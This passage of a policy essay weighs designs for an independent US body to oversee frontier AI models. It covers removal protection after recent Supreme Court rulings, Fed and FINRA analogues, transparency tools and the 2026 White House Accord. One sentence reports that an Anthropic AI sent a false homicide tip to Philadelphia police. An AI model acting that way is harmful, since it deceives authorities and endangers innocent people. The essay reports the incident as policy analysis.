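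| What the body does | Could Congress protect its members from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Tests models and reports to Congress | Probably |
| Hears appeals against other officials' decisions | Unclear, since the Court did not rule on bodies such as the Tax Court |
| Writes binding rules | No |
| Approves, blocks or recalls models | Almost certainly not |
| Imposes fines or sues companies | No |

The GAO, Congress's audit office, already works in roughly this way. Congress can remove its head, the comptroller general, by joint resolution, but only after a hearing and for one of five listed causes. An AI testing office with the same status could evaluate frontier models and publish the results, while a department under the president decided how to respond. This would protect testing, the part of oversight where independence is easiest to justify, from presidential control.

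The testing office would have trouble with a company that refused to hand over its model. Congress could make access compulsory, but the office could not sue to enforce the law. That would fall to the Justice Department, whose leaders answer to the president. The office would also be exposed to pressure from Congress. The majority in *Slaughter* warned that freeing officials from the president often just makes them more subservient to legislators. A committee chair with an AI company in their district, for example, might press the office to favor that company.

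### Doing without for-cause protection

A board with the power to block models would need a different defence. Sunstein thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could make his AI commission independent. As a fallback, he suggests that the president publicly agree to respect for-cause protection. Nobody could enforce the promise, but he thinks it could still be important.

Custom has long protected some regulators. Gorsuch noted that the statute of the Securities and Exchange Commission, on which ControlAI modelled its regulator, has never formally protected its members from dismissal. They were generally independent in practice until the June ruling. But they and their presidents assumed that the law protected them, and everyone now knows that it does not. A president's pledge would also suffer from time inconsistency, because a president could easily make it when the board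 opened but would have a strong reason to break it if the board refused a model the president wanted released. The next president would not have made the pledge at all.

Staggered terms lose most of their value without for-cause protection. As the majority explained in *Cook*, a term without such protection limits how long an official can serve but doesn't guarantee any minimum time in office. A member with a fourteen-year term could serve all fourteen years only if no president objected. Rules on party balance are also weaker than they look. The law allows no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners to come from one party, and Trump complied with it while leaving only two commissioners, both Republicans.

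A president who can fire board members would still have difficulty replacing them if the Senate had to approve new members and the president could not appoint temporary ones. The effect of the vacancies depends on whether companies need the board's permission to release an AI model. If they do, no model can be released while the board has too few members to vote, so a president who wants faster releases has a reason to keep it staffed. If companies may release models unless the board objects, the same vacancies would leave the board unable to block any release. A licensing system therefore gives the board some protection from a president who favours the industry, but none from one who wants to stop AI development.

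Dedicated funding may make matters worse, because it protects an agency from Congress, which is no longer the main threat to its independence. Gorsuch called control of appropriations the most notable tool Congress has left for influencing how presidents use the powers it gave away. Congress could not use that tool on a board that was funded by a levy on developers and whose members the president could fire. If Congress cannot protect the members from removal, it should probably keep control of the board's budget.

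Poulos also relies on binding standards for decisions, which could help more than the money. A president can replace a member who refuses to approve a model, but the replacement has to follow the same statute. If the law bars the sale of any model that fails a named test, a company's lawyers would at least worry about relying on an approval that ignored the result. But someone would have to be able to challenge that approval in court, and a member of the public who fears an accident usually has a harder time getting a hearing than a company that has lost a licence.

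State regulators, the other part of Poulos's plan, avoid the constitutional problem because the president has no power to fire state officials. A large state could make developers test their models before selling them to its residents, and a developer might apply the same standard everywhere to avoid running two versions. But Congress can override state law. States would also lack classified intelligence about attacks, and a dozen of them might compete for the same few testers. State regulators would be useful as a second check on the federal board but could not easily replace it.

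### Could the board live inside the Fed?

Since the Fed kept its protection, Congress might try to put the AI board there. The majority in *Cook* seems to have expected something like this. In a footnote, it declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed additional regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Deciding whether an AI model helps people make pathogens is very far removed from monetary policy.

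Placing an agency inside the Federal Reserve has not always protected it from presidential control. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau within the Federal Reserve System in 2010, but the Supreme Court still struck down the director's for-cause removal protection in *Seila Law*.

The Fed could take a narrower role. It already examines banks, so it could check how they use frontier models and how well they would cope if a model failed. The majority upheld the Fed's independence with its existing enforcement powers, so this work should not put that independence at risk. Licensing the developers of those models would be a new power, and a company that lost its licence would have a strong reason to challenge the Fed's independence in court. Supporters of the Fed might reasonably oppose licensing for that reason alone.

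### White House review and the courts

Even if its members kept their jobs, an AI board might not control its own rules. Since 1981 presidents have required agencies to send rules with large economic effects to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, before issuing them. Independent agencies were long outside this system, but a 2025 executive order extended it to many of them, as Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter*. Congress could exempt the AI board, as Poulos proposes, but a president could then fire any member who declined to share a draft rule.

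Courts have also reduced agencies' discretion to interpret the law. For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. If Congress told the board to stop models from "substantially helping" attackers, a judge would decide what counts as substantial. Congress could expressly authorise the board to define the term, but judges would still decide how far that authority went.

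Gorsuch would go further and have courts demand clear authorisation for any extraordinary power and send more disputes over penalties to juries. Congress would be wise to name each of the board's powers in the statute, including licensing, recalls and emergency orders, because a board that inferred these powers from a general duty of safety could lose its first major court case.

Courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of the law, which has one advantage for a board that the president controls. Suppose a president fires several members and their successors announce that the law permits a model their predecessors had blocked. Before 2024, a court might have accepted the new reading as reasonable. Now judges, who have life tenure, would decide for themselves what the law permits.

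### A central bank protected by treaty

The European Central Bank has firmer protection than any American agency because its independence comes from the EU's founding treaties, which can be changed only if every member state agrees. The treaties forbid the bank's decision-makers to take instructions from governments or EU institutions. They also protect the heads of national central banks. In 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption authority barred the governor of the country's central bank from his duties during a bribery investigation. He and the European Central Bank challenged the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice annulled it in 2019 because Latvia had not produced enough evidence.

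A treaty could give a European AI board the same strength, but it should leave the list of dangerous capabilities to ordinary law, because the list would need frequent revision and treaties are hard to change.

The United States could not copy this at home, because its Constitution outranks its treaties. An AI board with real enforcement powers could have the Fed's protection only if the Supreme Court's majority changed or the Constitution were amended, which requires the approval of three-quarters of the states.

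## To whom would the body answer?

If Congress found a way to protect an AI board from the president, the board could block a model that most voters wanted, or allow one that most voters feared, and elected officials could do little about it. People who admire central banks see that as the purpose of independence, but many other citizens would see it as a good reason not to create the board.

### The democratic objection

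The objection applies even if the experts are competent and honest. In the invented case, five members of the board decided that 60 days was long enough to keep a model with hacking abilities from the general public. A hospital administrator who had lived through a cyberattack might want a year. The owner of a small security firm that was not among the approved users might want no delay. They could agree about every test result and still disagree about the delay, because they stand to lose different things. The board's members would probably be richer and fonder of technology than most people, and their expertise would not correct for that.

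Katz and Miran make a similar complaint about the Fed. Two Fed officials resigned in 2021 after scandals over their personal trading, but when Katz and Miran wrote in 2024, none had lost a job over the worst inflation in four decades. In 2020 the Fed decided, without asking Congress, to let inflation run above 2 percent for a time, a decision they call "profoundly undemocratic", whatever its economic merits. An AI board could likewise change its definition of "substantial help" in a technical document, and that change might expose the public to more risk than most new laws do.

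Elected politicians could keep the biggest choice for themselves by setting the level of protection every year. That would answer part of the objection, but a published level couldn't determine whether a delay should last 60 days or 90. Defenders of a board can also point out that elected politicians often don't make these choices now. Anthropic, for example, chose the first users of Mythos Preview. Voters have more influence over an appointed board than over a company's executives. But they would have even more influence over a government department, so this argument supports public oversight more than it supports independence.

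### How the Fed answers for itself

In 1935 Congress ordered the Fed to record every policy vote and the reasons for it, and to publish the record annually. Legislators wanted more disclosure during the inflation of the 1970s, and a 1978 law required the Fed to report to Congress twice a year on its plans for the growth of money and credit. The Fed could miss its own targets if it explained why. Levin and Skinner (2023) recount in *Central Bank Undersight* that Congress dropped the duty to report these plans in 2000. The Fed's chair still testifies twice a year, but the law now requires only a general discussion of policy and the economy.

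The Fed also publishes a statement after each meeting, followed by minutes and, after five years, full transcripts. Alan Greenspan began releasing the minutes and transcripts under pressure from Congress, according to *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026). Much of this openness is custom, which a new chair can change. At Kevin Warsh's first meeting as chair, in June 2026, the Fed cut its statement to 132 words, from 341 in April, according to ABC News' *A quieter Federal Reserve could mean volatile markets, higher rates* (2026). Warsh thinks investors rely too heavily on the Fed's hints, and he also put its published projections and press conferences under review.

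In October he announced that the Fed would hold only seven rate-setting meetings in 2027 and six in 2028. He did not need a new law to do this. Gerlach (2026) points out in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?* that current law requires only four meetings a year and does not specify how often the committee must decide on rates. If Congress wanted an AI board to explain itself regularly, it would have to put the schedule in the statute.

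Levin and Skinner argue that Congress barely oversees the Fed. Other large agencies have inspectors general whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The Fed's Board appoints its own, who needs the chair's permission to investigate anything involving monetary policy. The law lets the GAO audit other parts of the Fed's work, but not monetary policy. Judges have also declined to get involved. In 1929 a court thought it would be "grotesque" to review the Fed's interest rates when conditions in the money market could change from hour to hour.

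Their main example of the cost is the Fed's bond purchases of 2020–22, which they expected to cost taxpayers more than $1 trillion in lost Treasury income, without a budget hearing. The purchases may still have been worth making, but that is a lot of money for Congress not to have discussed beforehand.

They also found that dissent had nearly vanished from the Fed's votes. Governors regularly voted against the majority from the late 1950s to the early 1990s, but none did between 2006 and 2023. Reserve Bank presidents dissented more than 80 times between 2006 and 2021, but nobody on the committee dissented in 2021, when inflation was accelerating and the Fed was still buying bonds.

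That finding is now out of date. According to Morningstar's *Just how divided is the Fed?*, the three rate cuts of 2025 drew one, two and then three dissents. Four members dissented in April 2026, the most since October 1992, according to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026). In July, three members opposed Warsh at his second meeting as chair. Reuters' *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (2026) notes that no Fed chair since the 1970s had met so much opposition so early.

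In October Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor whom President Trump had tried to fire, dissented in favor of raising interest rates, as did the president of the Cleveland Fed. It was Cook's first dissent since she joined the Board in 2022 (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). She cast it six days before the midterm elections, when Trump wanted rates cut. It is hard to imagine her doing so if he could have fired her at will.

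But dissent is not always a sign of independence. Stephen Miran, who wrote the 2024 critique with Katz, later became a governor and voted for lower rates than his colleagues wanted. Trump also wanted lower rates. Miran may have believed that lower rates were right, but his votes alone cannot show whether he did.

### More scrutiny or more control?

Andrew Levin proposed changes to the Fed in 2016, and a paper he wrote with Haedtler and others sets them out. Besides single seven-year terms, he wanted the public to own the Reserve Banks and to have access to their records under the freedom of information law. The GAO would review all the Fed's work every year. Reserve Banks would publish the names of candidates for their top jobs and let the public question them. Politicians would learn much more about the Fed and would nominate the Reserve Banks' directors, but they would gain no new power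 to dismiss anyone over policy.

Katz and Miran would let the president fire Federal Reserve governors at will. Fed governors and Reserve Bank presidents would serve single eight-year terms and could not work in the executive branch for four years afterwards. To keep the White House from controlling interest rates, all twelve Reserve Bank presidents would vote at every meeting, outnumbering the seven Fed governors. State governors would choose the boards that appoint the Reserve Bank presidents.

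This majority would be less secure than it looks, because the president could fire the Reserve Bank presidents too. The president could not choose their replacements, but the Board of Governors would have to approve them, and the president could fire any governors who refused.

Levin's plan would suit the part of an AI board that tests models, where the danger is that officials hide or slant what they find. The plan for more political control better suits decisions about how much risk to accept. But its regional element would work badly for AI. Economic conditions differ between Ohio and Texas, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens both states equally. California's governor would also choose regulators for some of the state's most valuable companies.

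*Reforming the Federal Reserve* (Anthony, Kedia and Michel, 2026) proposes making the Fed follow a fixed rule. This would avoid much of the accountability problem, because officials would have less discretion that needed oversight. An AI board could have less discretion too, but a fixed rule about what models may do would soon be out of date.

### Making the board explain itself

The easiest way to hold the board accountable is to require it to publish written reasons for every decision, along with the vote. The board would say which tests it relied on, how confident it was, and what benefits it expected the public to lose. Drafting the reasons might take a few days, so an emergency order should take effect first and the reasons should follow within a week. A company's lawyers would search the reasons for mistakes, and later applicants could use them to plan.

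Members who voted against the majority should explain their votes too. If someone stole the model in the invented case, the public would learn that two members had doubted the company's security from the start. This openness could make the board less independent, because it would show a president which members to dismiss and a company which ones to hire. If the president could dismiss members at will, the board might be wise to publish the arguments immediately and the names a year later, so that each member would be harder to judge in the meantime.

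The board should also make forecasts that outsiders could score. Suppose it approved ten models and gave each a 90 percent chance of keeping its safeguards intact for six months, and seven did. A common measure, the Brier score, takes the gap between each forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages the squares. Lower is better. The board would score

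(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.25

which is exactly what it would have scored by saying 50 percent every time. It might have been unlucky, since a board whose forecasts of 90 percent were accurate would still see three or more failures in ten about 7 percent of the time. Judging it fairly would take many more forecasts, and by then some members would have left.

Forecasts about blocked models are a bigger problem, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the models had been released. An overcautious board could hide its errors by blocking more models. It should therefore also forecast outcomes that can be observed even when it blocks a model, such as how soon a model that anyone can download will match the blocked one. Scoring the forecasts would take little time, though members might start to favour decisions whose outcomes were easy to predict.

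In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2 percent target. The governor must explain why inflation missed the target, what the Bank is doing about it and how long that will take. The first such letter was written in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1 percent. The Fed had a similar duty between 1978 and 2000 to explain its missed plans, but it had no numerical trigger.

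An AI board could be required to write to Congress whenever experts needed less time to defeat a model's safeguards than the president's standard required. In the invented case, the board would have had to write when testers found the 15-hour method. Publishing the letter that day would have told attackers that the method existed, so the board should have waited to publish until the company had repaired the model. The board should also have to write when it is slow, for example if half of its decisions in a quarter missed their deadlines. This requirement would take away almost none of the board's independence, since the board would still make the decisions. For the same reason, a board that did not mind embarrassment could go on writing letters for years without improving.

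### Who could overrule it?

Congress can always reverse an agency's decision by passing a new law, but a committee can stop the bill from reaching a vote. A legislative override procedure would guarantee a quick vote, perhaps within 30 days of the board's decision. The reversal would still have to pass both houses and get the president's signature, or enough votes to defeat a veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overrule an agency only by passing a law.

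An override would work badly for individual models. Making every release wait 30 days for Congress would slow the board unnecessarily, but if releases went ahead at once, Congress could not recall model weights already published. A company that the board ruled against would also spend the month lobbying. Congress should use the override for general standards, such as the definition of "substantial help", where a month's wait does less harm and no single company has everything at stake.

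Courts are better suited to individual disputes, and their reasons for leaving the Fed alone mostly do not apply to an AI board. Levin and Skinner quote a 1985 appeals court that thought it highly uncertain whether the Fed's policy had caused the plaintiffs' losses. If an AI board barred a company from selling its model, it would be clear that the board had caused the lost sales.

An ordinary court case can last more than a year, and by then the model would be obsolete. Congress could send every challenge to one appeals court, give the judges 60 days to rule, and leave the board's order in force meanwhile. A company that won would still have lost two months of sales, and two months might be most of its lead over a rival. Court review would also make the board somewhat less independent, and cautious officials might approve a doubtful model to avoid a lawsuit.

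An expiry date would force Congress to decide whether it still wanted the board. America's early central banks, the First and Second Banks of the United States, each had a twenty-year charter, and opponents blocked the renewal of both. Congress also gave the Federal Reserve Banks twenty-year charters in 1913, then made those charters permanent in 1927.

A twenty-year limit would be far too long for AI, and a five-year limit would keep the board more attentive to Congress. But in its fifth year the board would be wary of offending anyone, and some of its best staff would leave before the renewal vote. A company that wanted to end licensing would only have to prevent that vote, which is easier than winning a vote to repeal the law. Congress could reduce this danger by letting only the power to block models expire, while testing and reporting continued.

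### Checking what the board cannot publish

All these tools depend on information, and some of the board's information would be dangerous to publish. Different secrets need different checks.

Software flaws stay secret only until someone fixes them. In the invented case, the board could publish the list of flaws after the 50 days of repairs and a little more time for users to install them. Outside experts could then judge whether the board exaggerated the danger. This check would come too late to change the decision, but it would show whether to believe the board next time.

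Model weights should stay secret for much longer, but hardly anyone needs to see them to check the board's work. Auditors could inspect the records of who had copied the weights and repeat the board's tests on the board's own secure machines. Engineers from rival companies should not be allowed to do this, even though they might be the best qualified.

Classified findings, such as intelligence about a planned attack, are the hardest to check. The government shares its most sensitive intelligence with only a few members of Congress, who usually cannot discuss it with outside experts. These members would also have little technical help from within Congress, which closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. GAO auditors with security clearances could help, unless the statute barred them from auditing the board's main decisions, as the Fed's statute does.

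An inspector general could also look for misconduct, but each way of appointing one has a drawback. An inspector chosen by the board, as at the Fed, may be too friendly to it. One chosen by the president may not last, since Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. The head of the GAO, whom the president cannot dismiss, could appoint one, but a court might object if the inspector had any power to enforce the law.

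Judges can read secret evidence in private, but then the company cannot answer it. The court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents has partly solved this problem. Since 2015 it has been able to call on outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government. An AI company could have a similar lawyer, who would see the evidence but could not describe it to the client. Finding lawyers with both the clearance and the technical knowledge would add some delay.

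Officials might also use secrecy to hide their mistakes. The board should have to say publicly how many findings it has withheld, and a cleared reviewer should be free to say whether those findings would change a reader's conclusions. METR secured a similar right at Anthropic. The Fed's practice of publishing meeting transcripts after five years is another useful model, though that is a long wait in AI. The board could publish most of its discussions after two years, with any instructions for making a pathogen permanently removed.

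Companies would resist even this. Haedtler and colleagues describe a court case in which the Fed kept Reserve Bank records private. The judge accepted that disclosure might make the Reserve Banks less "cooperative and forthright" with their supervisor. AI companies have a better claim to privacy than the Reserve Banks because they are competing businesses. But a board with the legal power to demand records would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

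### Should public opinion bind it?

In late September 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults about AI. Sixty-four percent thought it was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought it was developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports almost the same overall figure for February, 63 percent, with another 16 percent unsure.

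These results weaken one version of the democratic objection, that cautious experts would hold back a technology the public wanted. They also weaken Bernanke's argument about elections, because politicians seeking re-election have some reason to slow AI down if most voters want that.

However, people who say AI is moving too fast may still vote based on petrol prices, and politicians have other concerns. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. About eight in ten adults in the poll said keeping AI under human control was highly important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

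The public also doesn't trust politicians much on this subject. Labow reports that 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. An independent board might appeal to these people, but they might also trust it no more than they trust the parties. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of registered voters polled lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and the board would be part of that government.

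The board could not work out what to do from polls, even if they showed a large and stable majority. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs, electricity bills, schoolwork or human extinction, and a board with a narrow remit could act on only the last. The poll question also mentioned no downsides to slowing AI, and some of the 64 percent would presumably change their minds if slower AI meant waiting an extra year for a cancer drug. If the board had to follow the polls from month to month, companies could not plan a training run, and anyone who could afford enough advertising could influence the board.

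Polls are a better guide for the politicians who set the level of protection, though a citizens' panel could be more useful to them. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 randomly chosen people spent five weekends on the country's abortion law and recommended making it much more liberal. Voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

A panel on AI could hear from biologists, companies and patients, then consider whether to delay every frontier model by two months to cut the yearly chance of an attack that killed 1,000 people from 2 percent to 1 percent. The delay would save ten lives a year on average. Pollsters rarely offer people such a choice. The president would have to respond publicly to the panel's recommendation before setting the next year's standard. Whoever chose the witnesses would have considerable influence over the result, and the panel's members, like the board's, would be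 unelected. The work would take several months, which is too slow for a decision about one model but fast enough for a standard that changes once a year.

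## Would another kind of institution do better?

Few of the most influential people in American AI policy in 2026 asked for anything like the Fed. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI proposed institutions modeled on those for aviation, stockbroking and nuclear inspection. Two members of Congress wanted a cabinet department, and a law professor wanted private standards like those in accounting. President Trump chose a voluntary agreement with the companies, so any new institution would have to improve on that agreement.

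### What the companies have agreed to

Trump signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord left open the possibility of future regulation but focused on four voluntary steps, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The steps had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published a list after its AI task force met the companies. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet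 to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His objection is strong, because one company could pay its auditor to attack a model for a thousand hours while another paid its auditor to confirm that a safety team existed, and both would have kept their promise. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but nobody can compare two audits that used different tests. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former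 FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

The Accord has the advantage of speed, since six companies had deadlines within ten weeks of signing. The government also treats some of the system as compulsory. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The task force then said that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional", according to Axios. It is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

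Trump had also signed an executive order in June that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In the invented case, 1,200 of the 3,000 software flaws would still be open after 30 days, but 90 days would be enough to repair them all and install the updates. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models, so that Congress can see it before writing a law.

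### An agency that can ground a model

In a June essay for Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposes oversight based on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every AI model above a compute threshold for the four dangers on Anthropic's list. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The testers could be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

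Amodei's best argument is about timing. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so binding rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required only transparency. He thinks Mythos Preview showed that the risks had arrived, and that society should now treat frontier models like aircraft or drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if badly designed. He adds that AI may soon need tighter controls, like those on nuclear material, but he would not impose them yet.

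Anthropic would have to obey these rules too, which makes the proposal more credible. But Axios notes that a complex certification process would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for the leading companies.

The main weakness is political control. Amodei wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but a president who can dismiss the agency's head could press the agency for either. The office that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants would have a similar power to block models and the same problem.

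Aviation also shows the risk of relying on private testers. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recall in *Who Can Say No?* that the regulator let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and that two crashes killed 346 people. Amodei's testers would at least be outsiders, and they would be more independent still if the government, not the developer, chose them.

### Compulsory tests without a veto

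OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require tests but let the company decide whether to release a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block anything. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Federal agencies could not use a frontier system that had not been through a recognised evaluation.

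Only publishing findings suits a new centre, which will make mistakes. In the earlier example of imperfect tests, 19 of the 27 models that the testers flagged were safe. A centre that only publishes its findings can wrongly flag a useful model without keeping it off the market. OpenAI would first build up the centre's staff, money and secure computers, and make evaluations compulsory only once the centre could handle them.

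However, if the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the law allowed 30 days, a test took 30 days, and the centre had staff for only two tests at once. If three developers submitted models in the same week, one could go on sale untested. Rivals often time their releases to compete with each other, so this would probably be fairly common.

OpenAI's plan also lets the company weigh its own revenue against the public's risk, which caused the problem in the worked example of time inconsistency. The blueprint partly addresses this by keeping companies liable for severe harm. Liability works well for damage a company can afford to pay for, but does much less to deter a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

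Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately proposed a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and countries and companies that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Altman's plan gives foreign governments a reason to cooperate, which a purely domestic agency cannot easily do.

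But this threat works only on countries that need American models. China has strong models, some of which anyone can download. Verification would also be harder than for nuclear weapons, because enriching uranium takes large plants that are hard to hide, while a model's weights fit on a few disks. Even the nuclear agency could not stop North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

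In June, AI executives offered the G7 governments a milder version, a common framework for setting standards under which companies would share some oversight duties. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable.

### A private regulator under a public supervisor

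In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. According to Nguyen and colleagues, participation would be voluntary at first and become a condition of selling in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

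Days later, news broke of the similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Accounts differ on who would supervise the new body. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, names the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as the first reports did. Gadinis, writing in September, says the body would report to a Treasury official. The plan may have changed in between.

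Thomas, who had proposed an AI SRO in April, gives the fullest design. Every developer with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to obey the SRO's rules, though foreign developers would have no vote. The SRO's staff would examine companies throughout a model's life, and models would have to pass its safety tests even for internal use. A company could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court.

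Thomas mainly argues that a private board can have the independence that Congress can no longer give a public regulator. The president can fire the heads of the supervising agency but not the directors of a private nonprofit. Only the SRO's board could remove its members, and their terms would last more than four years. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as they do at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

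FINRA's public governors hold a thin majority. If one of them sided with the industry, the board would split 11 to 11, and if two did, the industry would win. Thomas would also require each new independent governor to win majorities among both the industry governors and the independent ones. This should produce governors whom both groups respect, but on a board like FINRA's it would let five industry governors block any candidate for a public seat.

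An SRO could also pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Thomas says Congress never lets ordinary agencies do. A levy on computing providers would fund it, so it would not depend heavily on any single developer. It could write rules faster, too. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends the idea mainly for that speed, though a year earlier the newspaper had published an attack on SROs as unaccountable private bodies with powers that belong to government.

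The law also limits the board's independence, because courts do not let a private body make binding rules on its own authority. The supervising agency would have to approve every rule, and Thomas would let the agency write its own rules if the SRO failed to act. The agency would also approve the SRO's budget and could veto new board members. A president who controlled the agency could therefore block a strict rule without dismissing anyone. Thomas would require the agency to give reasons that a court could review, which would help prevent crude interference.

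Experience in finance suggests that government supervisors tend to take over the work of self-regulatory organizations (SROs). The Cato Institute describes how the SEC gradually came to determine the rules of its SROs and review their decisions, which commentators call "the federalization of self-regulation". It considers some of this justified, because SROs can fine firms and shut them out of a market. The courts have also strengthened government oversight. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, an SRO for brokerages, from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI SRO might likewise need the government's agreement before it could take a company's model off the market.

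### What financial crises suggest about SROs

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thinks advocates of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) have drawn the wrong lesson from finance. In a September piece for the Roosevelt Institute, he argues that SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026), also from the institute, makes the more political case that workers and civil society should have a say in AI safety. A board divided between the industry and respected experts would not guarantee them one.

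The history of the Fed supports Steele. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. But it had little power over non-members. Many of the city's trust companies, which took deposits much as banks did, had given up its services rather than keep the cash reserves it required. The worst runs in the panic of 1907 hit trust companies, and Congress created the Fed six years later.

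A voluntary AI body would have the same gap, because the developers most burdened by its rules would have the most reason not to join. The Accord already has this gap, since Microsoft trains its own models but is not among the six signatories. Compulsory membership would close it for American developers, which is why Thomas thinks an SRO needs a statute.

But compulsory membership does not prevent capture. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to act while dealers on the Nasdaq market avoided certain price quotes, which kept trading costs high for investors. Public regulators fail as well. SEC examiners suspected in 1997 that the financier Allen Stanford was running a fraud, but the agency did not sue him until 2009. These cases are a reason to want two bodies that can each act when the other does not, but they do not show that a government agency alone would do better.

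Nguyen and colleagues raise two problems that regulating brokers never involved. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and its findings might be national security secrets. They also doubt that European and Asian allies would accept international standards from an American body that the industry funds. An AI board would also attract spies, but it would have less trouble getting allies to accept its standards, because they are used to dealing with foreign governments' regulators.

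### A cabinet department and a pause

All these plans let development continue while the new institution is set up. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September bill from Sanders and Casar, would instead pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. The agency would have cabinet rank and take advice from a board of experts. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of abilities such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. People who tried to evade the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

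The pause is the bill's best feature for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. A new agency might need two years to hire testers and write rules. If AI becomes dangerous in one year, the agency will be ready in time only if developers have to wait. The bill would also bind all American developers at once, so none would fall behind another American company by pausing.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Today's frontier models arguably meet that definition, so the agency could have to supervise the destruction of models that hospitals and software companies already use. The bill also covers systems that "can easily be modified" to reach this level, which developers would struggle to identify in advance.

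The agency would have less independence than any other regulator in this debate, because the president can fire a cabinet secretary at will. A president who wanted fast releases could open the agency quickly with weak rules. One who opposed AI could leave the rules unfinished, and the pause would continue without another vote in Congress. People who dislike government by experts might prefer this, since voters would know whom to blame. But it would give a single official more control over a major industry than the Fed's chair has over interest rates. Foreign developers could also continue during the pause until the United States negotiated the international agreements the bill calls for.

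### Private standards and outside auditors

Stavros Gadinis starts from the June ruling that left every federal regulator except the Fed under the president's control. He would move rule-writing outside government altogether. Developers already publish safety frameworks and reports on each model, and outsiders often test models before release. Gadinis thinks the industry still lacks a common written standard and auditors who check that each company has followed it.

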